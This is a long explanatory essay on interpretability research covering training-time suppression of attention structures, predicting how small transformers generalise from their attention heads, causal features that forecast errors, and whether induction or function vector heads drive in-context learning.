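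Loss in the models with suppressed structure began to drop at about 6,000 steps, well before the usual drop. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an alternative strategy that relies on the general content of a long stretch of text instead of local grammar. As evidence, they report that the early improvement came first on predictions with long contexts, and that attention in these models depended less on the distance between words.

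They then tested whether a model could benefit from both strategies if the penalty stopped early. When they stopped it after 3,000 steps, the attention structure appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training, and the loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because they chose 3,000 steps for giving the lowest loss at 100,000 steps. The advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

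Longer suppression was harmful. Models did worst when the penalty stopped during the transition at around 6,000 steps. When it continued well beyond that point, the usual jump in syntactic attention never happened, even after the penalty ended.

### Leftovers of training

Naomi Saphra, a co-author of the BERT study, argues that researchers often misread a trained network because they ignore how it developed. She named this mistake in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. The essay begins with the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Europeans once believed that the host bird was honoured to feed such a guest. Only the evolutionary history shows that the cuckoo is exploiting the host.

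Chen and colleagues apply to neural networks two ideas from evolutionary biology about features that can look useful but aren't. A *spandrel* is a by-product that never had a function, which some biologists think is true of the human chin. A *vestigial* structure, such as the human tailbone, has lost the function it once had.

Interventions during training can help distinguish spandrels from vestigial structures. Preventing a spandrel from forming should not affect a network's performance, whereas suppressing a vestigial structure should be harmful early in training and harmless later. Ranadive and colleagues found the second pattern for selective neurons in the early and middle layers, and call them a vestige of early training. Throughout training, however, ablating selective neurons in the last block of layers did more damage than ablating random ones, so the description does not fit that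 block.

In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra gave selective neurons as an example of a possible leftover from training and said that preventing them improves performance. A moderate penalty on selectivity did improve ResNet18's performance on Tiny ImageNet, but there was no improvement on CIFAR-10, and strongly suppressing selectivity from the start of training was harmful on ImageNet. Her general argument still holds, because the amount of selectivity in a trained network is a poor guide to how much the network needs.

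It is unclear whether syntactic attention also becomes unnecessary once a model has learned grammar. Chen and colleagues suppressed it from the start of training, either permanently or for a limited time, but did not begin suppressing it after it had formed. Their results suggest that BERT needs syntactic attention to learn grammar, but a trained model might be able to lose it gradually and keep its grammatical ability.

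### Why the verdicts differ

Part of the difference is that class selectivity describes how information is divided among neurons, while syntactic attention moves information between words. A group of neurons can identify a cat even if none of them responds only to cats. But a penalty on attention between grammatically linked words obstructs the direct route for information between them, and an indirect route through other words may be harder to learn.

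Leavitt and Morcos measured overall accuracy, whereas Chen and colleagues' clearest claim about syntactic attention concerns a test designed to isolate grammar. If they had reported only the GLUE scores at 300,000 steps, syntactic attention would have looked nearly as dispensable as class selectivity.

The amount of suppression also matters. ResNet18 improved when it lost about a third of its selectivity and got worse when it lost much more than two-thirds. The BERT experiment compared ordinary models with models in which the structure never clearly emerged. A milder penalty might have shown that BERT also develops more of its structure than it needs, which would fit the lack of correlation among the 25 public copies.

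### What else a penalty changes

A training-time intervention sets the penalty, not the structure. It tells us

P(behaviour | do(penalty added))

while the question is about P(behaviour | do(structure absent)). The two can differ because the penalty has side effects or because the network evades it.

Side effects are the main threat to a finding that a structure is needed. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the BERT penalty also discourages attention to nearby words, and Chen and colleagues found that the suppressed models did attend less to nearby words. The models' grammar may have suffered because they lost track of local word order, rather than because they lacked heads for particular relations. An equally strong penalty on attention to nearby words with no grammatical link would help separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true cause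 may be something closely associated with the structure they targeted.

The selectivity penalty also has side effects. Ranadive and colleagues observed that raising or lowering selectivity made networks over-predict some classes during the first few epochs. They also cite later work by Leavitt and Morcos in which less selective networks were more robust to natural image distortions, while more selective ones were more robust to deliberate attacks.

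The main threat to a finding that a structure is not needed is that the network may have kept the structure in a form the penalty misses. Selectivity might remain in combinations of neurons, for example. The BERT penalty has a different gap, because it counts only the strongest attention that any head gives to a linked word. One head with an attention of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.8, but four heads with 0.2 each give a penalty of only 0.2, although the total attention is the same. A model could therefore keep some of the grammatical connection by spreading it across several heads. The suppressed models were worse at grammar anyway, so if this happened, the experiment underestimates how much the connection matters.

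Goodfire's essay *intentional design* claims that many attempts to use interpretability during training fail because they work against what the model is being trained to learn. Goodfire develops tools for steering training, so it has a commercial interest in its own approach, but evasion is one way such a failure could happen.

The compute needed for training also limits replication. Leavitt and Morcos could do 20 runs per setting with small image classifiers, while Chen and colleagues had three with BERT. Matthew Leavitt is also an author of all three training-time studies discussed here, so their shared conclusion that studying finished networks can be misleading is not fully independent evidence.

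## Predicting how 270 small transformers treat unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers for *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* and found a link between attention and behaviour strong enough to forecast how a model would treat inputs unlike any in its training data. Among the 25 public copies of BERT, by contrast, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. But when Li and colleagues ablated the attention in their own models, they found that some of the heads that correlated with a behaviour were suppressing it. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early workshop version of the study, challenges the view that only causal intervention can explain what a model does.

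### Two rules that fit the same data

The models had to label strings of up to 40 round brackets True or False. Two rules fit the strings they learned from. Under *equal counts*, a string is True if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under *nesting*, every closing bracket must also have an earlier opening bracket to match. To state this exactly, let the *depth* after j symbols be

d(j) = o(j) − c(j)

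where o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. Equal counts requires a depth of 0 at the end of the string. Nesting also requires that the depth never falls below 0 on the way.

The string)( separates the two rules.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The string `())(` has two opening and two closing brackets, so it is True under equal counts. But its third symbol is a closing bracket with no opening bracket left to match, which takes the depth to −1, so the string is False under nesting. Li and colleagues call a symbol with negative depth a *violation*.

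Of the 16 possible strings of four brackets, two satisfy both rules, ten satisfy neither, and four, including ))((, have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. The researchers kept all strings of this last kind, whatever their length, out of the training data. Each model trained for five passes over 200,000 strings of various lengths, half satisfying both rules and half satisfying neither, so either rule would label every training string correctly.

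The unfamiliar test set contained only strings that had equal counts but were not nested. Li and colleagues scored it by the nesting rule, so a model's accuracy is the share of strings it labels False. A model that follows the nesting rule scores 100%, and one that follows the equal-count rule scores 0%. The word "accuracy" is a convention here, because nothing in the training data makes nesting the right rule.

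### What the models learned

All 270 models, 15 for each of the 18 configurations, labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. Their scores on unfamiliar strings varied widely. Sixty-six models scored 0%, 28 scored at least 90%, and only three followed nesting without exception. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could move a model's score by more than 90 percentage points.

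How a model treated unfamiliar inputs depended strongly on its depth. Of the 66 models that followed the equal-count rule perfectly, 61 had one layer and five had three. Two-layer models were the most likely to learn nesting, while three-layer models varied most.

A construction shows why nesting is easier with a second layer. If each opening bracket counts as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the symbols so far computes their average, which at position j is d(j)/j, where d(j) is the running total. At the end of the string this average is 0 exactly when the counts are equal, so one layer is enough to check for equal counts. For nesting, the first layer's MLP can turn every negative average into a positive warning and every other average into 0. A head in the second layer can then average the warnings, so neither head has to pick out a particular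 symbol. For the string ())( the first averages are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0, the warnings are 0, 0, 1/3 and 0, and the final average is 1/12. A final average above 0 means that the string contains a nesting violation.

Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 instead labelled an unfamiliar string True whenever it began with an opening bracket. They scored about 55%, because about 55% of the test strings begin with a closing bracket. This rule would fail badly on familiar strings, where the same models followed a better one. Most one-layer models seem to have gone through a phase in which they labelled unfamiliar strings by their first symbol, and those trained with weight decay all left it. Li and colleagues therefore regard the rule as a leftover of early training that weight decay removes.

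### Heads that track depth

The models read the string up to an end marker and classify it there. Li and colleagues therefore looked at where each head attended from that marker, using strings that contained both violations and other symbols. A head counted as *hierarchical* if its attention followed one of two patterns on at least 80% of these strings.

- A *violation-detecting* head favours the violations.
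- A *sign-matching* head favours the violations if the last symbol is itself a violation, and the other symbols if it is not.

On)( a violation-detecting head would favour the third symbol. A sign-matching head would favour the other three, because the string ends at depth 0.

Hierarchical heads occurred mostly in the 180 models with two or three layers. Li and colleagues predicted that any of these models with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings would label most of the unfamiliar strings False. This was true of 96% of the models with such a head. But only 68% of the models that labeled most unfamiliar strings False had a detectable head, so the prediction missed the rest. Those models may have used evenly spread attention, as in the construction above.

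The 96% success rate is less impressive given that only 2% of two-layer models leaned clearly towards equal counts. A forecaster who knew nothing about a two-layer model's internals would already have predicted that it wouldn't follow that rule. Hyperparameters are an obvious confounder, because depth and weight decay affect both which heads form and which rule the model follows.

### Does looking inside add anything?

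Li and colleagues compared three predictors on held-out models. The first was whether the model had a hierarchical head. The second used five general statistics, such as the largest single attention weight, describing attention from the end marker and how much positions attend to themselves. These statistics were defined without reference to nesting. The third used only the model's depth, number of heads and weight decay.

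They scored the predictors by *AUROC*, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen model that follows nesting above a randomly chosen one that does not. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Random held-out models | Held-out combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

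For the middle column, they fitted the predictors on 150 models and tested them on the other 120. The hyperparameters predicted behavior much better than measurements of the models' internals did, so someone who knew how a model had been trained, and had seen others trained the same way, would have gained little by looking inside it.

For the last column, they held out all 30 models that shared a depth and a weight decay. The hyperparameters' score fell almost to chance. This was nearly inevitable, because the 30 models differ only in their seeds and their number of heads, and the number of heads had no significant effect on the rule. The heads' score of 0.73 was still above chance, which shows that the heads distinguish models with the same depth and weight decay. A confounder at the level of those settings could not explain this. The drop from 0.85 suggests that part of the pooled score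 came from differences between settings.

Comparing models within the same setting supports the same conclusion. In every multilayer setting where the models' scores varied widely, the median model without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of models with one.

The general statistics predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads, although they use no concept of depth. The forecast based on the heads is easier to interpret, because a person can see what a violation-detecting head attends to and why it might be associated with nesting. The predictor based on general statistics combines 15 numbers in a large set of decision trees.

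### Heads that suppress the rule they go with

To find out what the attention did, Li and colleagues made every head in a model spread its attention evenly and left everything else unchanged. They ablated all the heads at once so that every model received the same treatment, whether it had no hierarchical heads or several.

The effect of ablation on unfamiliar strings depended on the type of head. Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at nesting, as expected if those heads helped carry out the rule, but models with sign-matching heads became better at it. Both types were about equally correlated with nesting, so a researcher who had only the correlations would have supposed that both supported the rule. With only the ablations, the researcher might have expected to find sign-matching heads in models that followed equal counts.

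Ablating all attention could also remove other heads that accompany the hierarchical ones. Li and colleagues therefore ablated heads one at a time, and also replaced each head's attention with its average pattern. The effects stayed in the same direction, though they were smaller for single heads.

The reversal appeared when the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. But when they sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for the forecasts, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. So the heads that suppressed the rule, though they also correlate with nesting, are not quite the ones used for the forecasts.

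The definition of sign-matching may help to explain this. Every unfamiliar string has equal counts and so ends at depth 0. On these strings, a sign-matching head always favours the symbols that are not violations, so it gives less attention to the evidence a model needs to judge nesting. A head that spread its attention evenly would pick up more of that evidence. The sign-matching pattern can be useful on familiar strings, many of which end below 0.

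Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching heads may be spandrels, by-products of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They reject the idea that the heads are vestigial, because weight decay made them more common but eliminated the first-symbol rule.

### An ablation that looks harmless

On familiar strings, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. Testing the models on familiar data alone would have suggested that their attention patterns hardly mattered. The effect on familiar strings was also only weakly related to the effect on unfamiliar ones, with a correlation of 0.24 across models.

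Li and colleagues propose that the models contain backup circuits that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. This would be a case of the preemption Mueller described, with the added problem that the backups work only on some inputs. A simpler explanation is that the ablation may have destroyed the models' ability to check nesting but left their ability to count intact. Familiar strings never require a model to check nesting, because counting brackets is enough, and evenly spread attention is well suited to counting.

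Under either explanation, if ablating a component has no effect on familiar data, that is weak evidence that the component is unimportant. Li and colleagues recommend testing causal claims on unfamiliar inputs too.

### Seventy-nine models that turn statements into questions

Transformers are rarely used to classify brackets, so Li and colleagues repeated the study with language models that turn English statements into questions. They took this task from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), which examines how training data affects whether a model learns a grammatical rule or a shortcut based on word order.

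The familiar statement "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes the question "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can produce this question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are always the same word in the training data, but they differ in the unfamiliar statement "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

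The 79 models had six layers and about 19 million weights each, over a hundred times as many as the largest bracket models. They differed essentially only in their seeds, so hyperparameters could not confound the comparison. All of them handled familiar statements perfectly.

The internal measure was again a type of attention head, this time one in the first three layers that gave more than 20% of its attention to the main auxiliary, from the point where the question begins, on at least 80% of familiar statements. Fifty-nine models had such a head. Li and colleagues report that 76% of these models favoured the main auxiliary on unfamiliar statements, and that they made up 85% of all the models that did so. These figures imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head followed the grammatical rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. The AUROC was 0.76, similar to the result for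 brackets within a single setting. But knowing whether a model had such a head improved only modestly on a blind guess, since about two-thirds of all 79 models followed the grammatical rule.

Ablating the heads changed almost nothing. Replacing their attention patterns with average ones raised the models' preference for the main auxiliary by 0.2 percentage points, and replacing them with evenly spread attention lowered it by 0.7. Neither change was distinguishable from zero, and every model still handled familiar statements perfectly. These heads therefore neither supported nor suppressed the rule in any way the ablations could detect. The reversal that Li and colleagues saw with brackets proves only that such a case can exist, and they accept that it is not a general result.

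It is also unclear what these heads detect. In familiar statements, the main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to it could be detecting either. Li and colleagues call it a main-auxiliary head, but "first-auxiliary head" would also fit its behaviour on familiar statements.

### Prediction as a goal in its own right

Joshi and colleagues hold that claims about how a model works need causal evidence. Li and colleagues mostly avoid such claims. They want to predict how a model will behave on untested inputs, so they need an internal measure that is reliable but not necessarily a cause of that behavior. If engineers could tell from familiar data where a model was likely to fail, they could write test cases for those weak points before releasing it.

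They draw a comparison with genetics. Twin studies, which compare identical with fraternal twins, are correlational, and geneticists value them highly. Editing a single gene is an intervention, but it can be less informative because genes interact and the edit may disrupt unrelated processes. Ablating part of a trained network carries a similar risk, because the rest of the network has adapted to that part.

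The analogy with twin studies is helpful but incomplete. Twin studies are informative because researchers know that the two kinds of twins differ in how many of their genes they share. Nobody has listed the ways in which two training runs with different seeds differ, so a correlation across seeds can't identify which difference was responsible.

Li and colleagues describe their position as *instrumentalist*. In the philosophy of science, a realist holds that a successful theory describes things that exist, such as quarks. An instrumentalist holds that the aim is to predict observations, and that a quark may be only a convenient variable for doing so. On this view, "hierarchical head" is a useful term if it helps predict behaviour, whether or not the model contains a separate mechanism for tracking hierarchy. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's algorithm leaves traces in its activations,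 and that these traces can be informative even if they play no part in running the algorithm.

This aim is coherent, and the ablations do not count against it. However, the correlation is evidence only that a new model from the same kind of training run is more likely to nest if it has a hierarchical head, not that adding such a head would make a model nest.

### Causal features that predict mistakes

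Other evidence suggests that even researchers who only want to predict a model's behavior should look for causes. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether a language model would answer a particular question correctly. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2024, and compared three kinds of evidence: the model's confidence in its answer, activations chosen without regard to their causal role, and activations that patching had linked to how the model solves the task.

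Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, is easiest to follow on the task that Makelov and colleagues used, in which the model must name the person to whom John gave a bottle of milk. The model computes whether the answer is the first or the second name and stores that position in certain activations.

1. Run the model on a test sentence whose answer needs checking, and record the activations that should contain the position.
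2. Patch them into several other sentences that the model is known to complete correctly.
3. Check whether each patched run gives the name in the position that the original answer implies. If the model answered the test sentence with the first name, each patched run should give its own first name.

The predicted reliability of the answer is the share of patched runs that pass. If few pass, the model probably did not reach its answer by its usual method, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

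Huang and colleagues then altered the prompts in ways that left the task the same but made the model less accurate. The table shows the AUROC (0.5 is again chance) for four of their ten alterations. Where they tried several versions of confidence or counterfactual simulation, the table shows the best reported score.

| Task and alteration | Confidence | Probe on the last token of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
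|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, in another currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Facts, with different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten alterations. Many activations predicted mistakes on ordinary prompts, but few still did so on altered prompts, and those were mostly the ones that had a causal effect on the answer.

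Counterfactual simulation had a smaller advantage where the researchers knew less about how the model solved the task. On ordinary multiple-choice questions from many subjects, it scored 0.79, slightly below confidence at 0.81. The researchers knew nothing about the mechanism there except the format that the questions shared. The method also needs several extra runs of the model for each answer. On the price task, it did well only when the researchers could extract the answer from the model's text. A version that compared the first few tokens scored 0.62, no better than confidence.

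Some activations in early layers had strong effects when patched but predicted mistakes on altered prompts poorly, so causal influence alone did not make a feature predictive. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes these activations easily whether or not it answers correctly. Finding the features also depended on distributed alignment search, which can succeed at a place the model does not normally use. The features' success in predicting mistakes on altered prompts is some evidence that the model normally uses most of them.

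### Whether the two findings conflict

Li and colleagues compared models, whereas Huang and colleagues compared inputs to one model. The forecasts therefore have to survive different kinds of change.

In a single model, the weights are constant and the inputs change. An activation the model does not use can still correlate with right answers because of a pattern in the training prompts, such as a dollar sign that accompanies prices. That correlation disappears when the prompts no longer follow the pattern. An activation the model uses to work out its answer is more likely to remain informative.

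In a comparison across models, the inputs stay the same and the weights differ. A structure can correlate with a rule because the same course of training tends to produce both, whether or not the structure helps carry out the rule. The correlation will hold for new models as long as they come from similar training, but it may fail if the training changes. Flatness correlated with better generalization until researchers looked at networks for which high learning rates were harmful. Hierarchical heads might likewise stop predicting which rule a model follows if someone changed the optimizer or the data.

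Huang and colleagues' claim that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour is probably too strong for comparisons between models. The question-forming models look like a counterexample, because their heads predicted which rule a model followed and ablating those heads had no effect. This evidence is not conclusive, since other heads might have compensated for the loss, and an AUROC of 0.76 is less reliable than Huang and colleagues had in mind. Together, the two studies suggest that a causal role makes a feature a safer predictor within one model but is neither necessary nor sufficient for prediction in general.

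### Repairing a model needs more than a forecast

Suppose an engineer wants a bracket model to follow nesting more closely. The correlations would suggest encouraging both kinds of hierarchical head. But the ablations suggest that more sign-matching heads could make the model worse on the strings that matter, so the engineer can't use a forecast to decide which heads to keep.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats repair and prediction as separate uses of interpretability with different standards. A claim meant for repair has to be causal and falsifiable. Researchers should name a stable component, state what changing it will do, and specify what result would prove the claim wrong. For prediction, they have to identify in advance which inputs will cause problems.

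They do not think current causal methods usually meet the standard for repair. Steering along a supposed feature often affects several behaviours at once, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, and does not show which of several features is the real cause. In one case they cite, a feature that represented refusal in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also cite successes, including a system for grading knee X-rays that improved when medical experts corrected its intermediate judgements. That system had learned its intermediate concepts from expert labels, so nobody had to discover them afterwards.

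Lee and colleagues also describe a problem that affects both forecasts and repairs. If a translation model is trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that makes it choose masculine words might be detecting either doctors or men, and no test on that text can show which. The model is biased if the neuron detects doctors, but may not be if it detects men. The heads in the question-forming models are ambiguous in the same way. Testing them on unfamiliar statements would show which auxiliary they follow, but a researcher who had such statements could test the model's behaviour on them directly.

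### From brackets to real models

Li and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept, and the task made prediction unusually easy. They designed the data to allow two rules, so they knew in advance what a model might do on unfamiliar inputs and what kind of attention might go with each rule. Even so, some one-layer models followed a third rule. Nobody has a list of the rules that a chatbot's training data allows. The bracket models were also very small, with at most about 150,000 weights. Training them and some networks of an older type for comparison took only about 25 hours on a high-end graphics processor. In larger models, attention heads may be less specialised and runs may vary less from seed to seed. This kind of comparison also requires sets of models that differ only in seed, and researchers have few such sets of large models.

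Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, applied the same approach to more realistic networks. They compared their internal measures to blood pressure and cholesterol, which doctors used to anticipate illness before understanding the biology. They trained image classifiers on one set of classes, using five architectures and many hyperparameter settings. Then they tested how well a simple classifier could use each network's final activations to recognise classes the network had never seen.

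Networks with almost identical accuracy on familiar classes differed markedly on new ones. The best warning signs came from the geometry of the activations for each familiar class. One was a low *effective dimension*, which means that the activations for a class vary in few directions relevant to telling the classes apart. The other was a low value of a quantity called *utility*. Both appear in a formula for how many neurons a network needs, on average, to keep its classes separable:

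N = P × D / [Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)]

Here P is the number of classes, D the effective dimension, Ψ the utility and R a measure of how spread out each class is. A lower D reduces N, which makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but it was also associated with worse performance on new classes. Chou and colleagues interpret this as overspecialisation, in which a network discards distinctions that the familiar classes do not require but new ones might.

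They then compared older and newer sets of weights for 20 public architectures trained on ImageNet. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy, but where the older weights had higher dimension and utility, they did better on new classes. The developers had changed several parts of the training recipe between versions, so the comparison cannot show that a higher dimension causes better transfer. Someone choosing between two sets of weights can use the relation without knowing whether it is causal, as long as it holds for those networks. After what happened to sharpness, results from 20 architectures trained on one dataset are weak evidence that it will.

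## Induction heads and in-context learning

Ablating attention heads took little compute in the small bracket models, but it takes far more in a model with billions of weights. This difference affected how one of the best-known claims in interpretability was tested. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that one kind of attention head, the *induction head*, might account for most of a large language model's in-context learning, its ability to learn from the text it is given. They tested this by ablation in small models and relied mainly on correlations in large ones. Later researchers have ablated larger models and altered training, and their results depend heavily on how in-context learning is defined.

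### How an induction head copies

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. For example, if the text is "lamp river seven lamp", with one token per word, the head raises the probability that "river" comes next. It relies on a second head in an earlier layer.

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each word to the word before it and copies that word's identity forward. The hidden state at "river" now records that "lamp" came before it.
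2. In the later layer, the induction head compares the final "lamp" with these records. They match at "river", so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies the identity of "river" to the output, and the model predicts "river".

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that one layer is not enough, because the states at "river" and at the final "lamp" have nothing in common until the first step links them. They also studied how the mechanism forms, using a simplified two-layer network that had to look up labels in a list. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training on this task can change only 19 independent quantities. Three of these grew large, one for each step above. When the researchers let only those three change, the induction head formed slightly sooner. These results come from theory and synthetic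 data, so they show how an induction head can form but not what it contributes to a language model.

To find induction heads in a trained model, Olsson and colleagues gave it a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. An induction head has to attend to the token that followed the current token last time (*prefix matching*) and raise that token's probability (*copying*). Because the tokens are random, a head can't pass by using ordinary associations between words.

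This test defines the head by its behaviour, so heads that use different mechanisms can pass it. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head records the position of the previous "lamp" and the induction head attends to the position after it.

In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a test of the three-step account in which his group replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss that ablating the previous-token head would have caused. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The account therefore describes most, but not all, of what these heads do in very small models.

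### Two meanings of in-context learning

One meaning of *in-context learning* is that a model predicts later parts of a text better than earlier parts. The model's *loss* on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to that token. Olsson and colleagues compared the losses on the 50th and 500th tokens, averaged over many texts:

token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

(They subtracted in the opposite order, but the later studies use this one.) A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th.

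The other meaning of in-context learning is *few-shot learning*, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should continue with "Cairo". Researchers measure few-shot learning as accuracy on such tasks. An induction head that only copies text from the prompt cannot produce "Cairo", because the word does not appear there.

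Olsson and colleagues chose the first meaning because it did not depend on which tasks they picked, and accepted that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. They also suggested how induction heads could contribute to few-shot learning. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found heads that passed the random-token test but also did something more abstract. One helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word that should come next in the other language. Another directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines that followed the same template as the current one, even when the words differed. Induction heads can therefore do more than copy literally, but we cannot tell from a few selected heads how much of few-shot learning works this way.

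### A sudden change in 34 models

The group studied 34 transformers at many points in training. The small ones had one to six layers, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion weights. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within a narrow period, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

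The timing is much less precise for the large models. The group had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each, saved at doubling intervals, so about one per model fell between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. These checkpoints are too sparse to show whether the induction heads or the improved predictions came first.

The number of models also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Each model came from a single training run, and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order. After the sudden change, every multilayer model had a token-loss difference of about 0.4 nats, regardless of size, so comparing finished models shows little except that one-layer models differ from the rest.

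Most of the correlation is therefore over time, within each training run, where anything else that develops in the same period could be a confounder. The group thinks the most convincing alternative is that other heads that combine information across layers form at the same time. Large models have room for many such heads, which together might matter more than the induction heads.

### Making induction heads easier to form

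To get beyond co-occurrence, the group changed the architecture. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position. In the altered models, each key was a blend of two neighbouring keys:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

where training sets s between 0 and 1 for each head. A head can now match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer, so even a one-layer model can form an induction head.

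If induction heads cause the sudden improvement, it should now appear in one-layer models and might come sooner in deeper ones. One-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before.

This training-time intervention rules out chance as the reason the two onsets coincided. But blended keys help with any computation that uses the preceding token, so they may have made other computations easier besides induction. The group trained altered models with only one or two layers and considered the result weak evidence about large models.

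### The cost of ablating every head

Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations on the small models, removing one head at a time. In the small models without MLPs, nearly all of the token-loss difference seemed to come from induction heads. The ablation was designed to leave the attention patterns of later heads unchanged, so it missed what previous-token heads contribute by influencing where induction heads attend.

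Ablating most other heads increased the token-loss difference. The group's explanation is that the model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or by copying from the context. When ablation damages the first ability, more predictions depend on copying, so measured in-context learning rises even though the model has got worse.

Ablating the large models would have taken too much compute, so the group did not do it. It estimated that a full set of ablations takes compute proportional to about N^1.33 for a model with N weights, because the compute for each run grows as N and the number of heads grows as N^0.33. A model ten times larger would need about 21 times (10^1.33) as much compute. Each ablation also had to run on 10,000 texts for every checkpoint.

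In the group's own models, the compute needed to ablate every head appears to rise faster than this. The smallest full-scale model has 13 million weights and 32 heads, while the largest has 13 billion weights and 1,600 heads. The formula gives about ten times as many heads for a thousandfold increase in size, but the largest model has 50 times as many. Ablating all of its heads would therefore take about 50,000 times as much compute as in the smallest model, rather than 10,000 times. Attribution patching could now produce a shortlist of heads with far less compute.

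Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They called the overall case circumstantial. Many later readers treated it as settled, and took it to cover few-shot learning as well.

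### Function vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, another kind of attention head that might explain in-context learning. Function vector heads produce a *function vector*, a set of activations that represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model do the task without any examples. Researchers find function vector heads by activation patching.

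1. Record a head's average output on prompts with correct examples of a task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Patch the recorded average into the head and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In each model, they took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score. The two groups did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But the scores were related, since in most models the top function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score.

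That relation is a confounder, because ablating the strongest induction heads also removes heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablation of each type of head while sparing the top 2% of the other type.

Without the exclusions, removing either induction heads or function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy, though removing function vector heads reduced it more. With the exclusions, removing induction heads from models with over a billion weights reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still reduced it a lot. The gap widened with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

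The comparison somewhat favors function vector heads. They are scored by how much they change answers on few-shot tasks, so removing them will probably affect few-shot performance more than removing induction heads, which are scored by how they attend to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt selected and tested heads on different tasks, which prevents overfitting to particular tasks but does not remove this advantage. The result still shows that the heads few-shot learning depends on most are mainly not those with the highest induction scores.

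### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did. In their smallest models, however, removing either type of head affected it no more than removing random heads did. This result fits poorly with the strong effects Olsson and colleagues found in small models, though those effects were clearest in models without MLPs.

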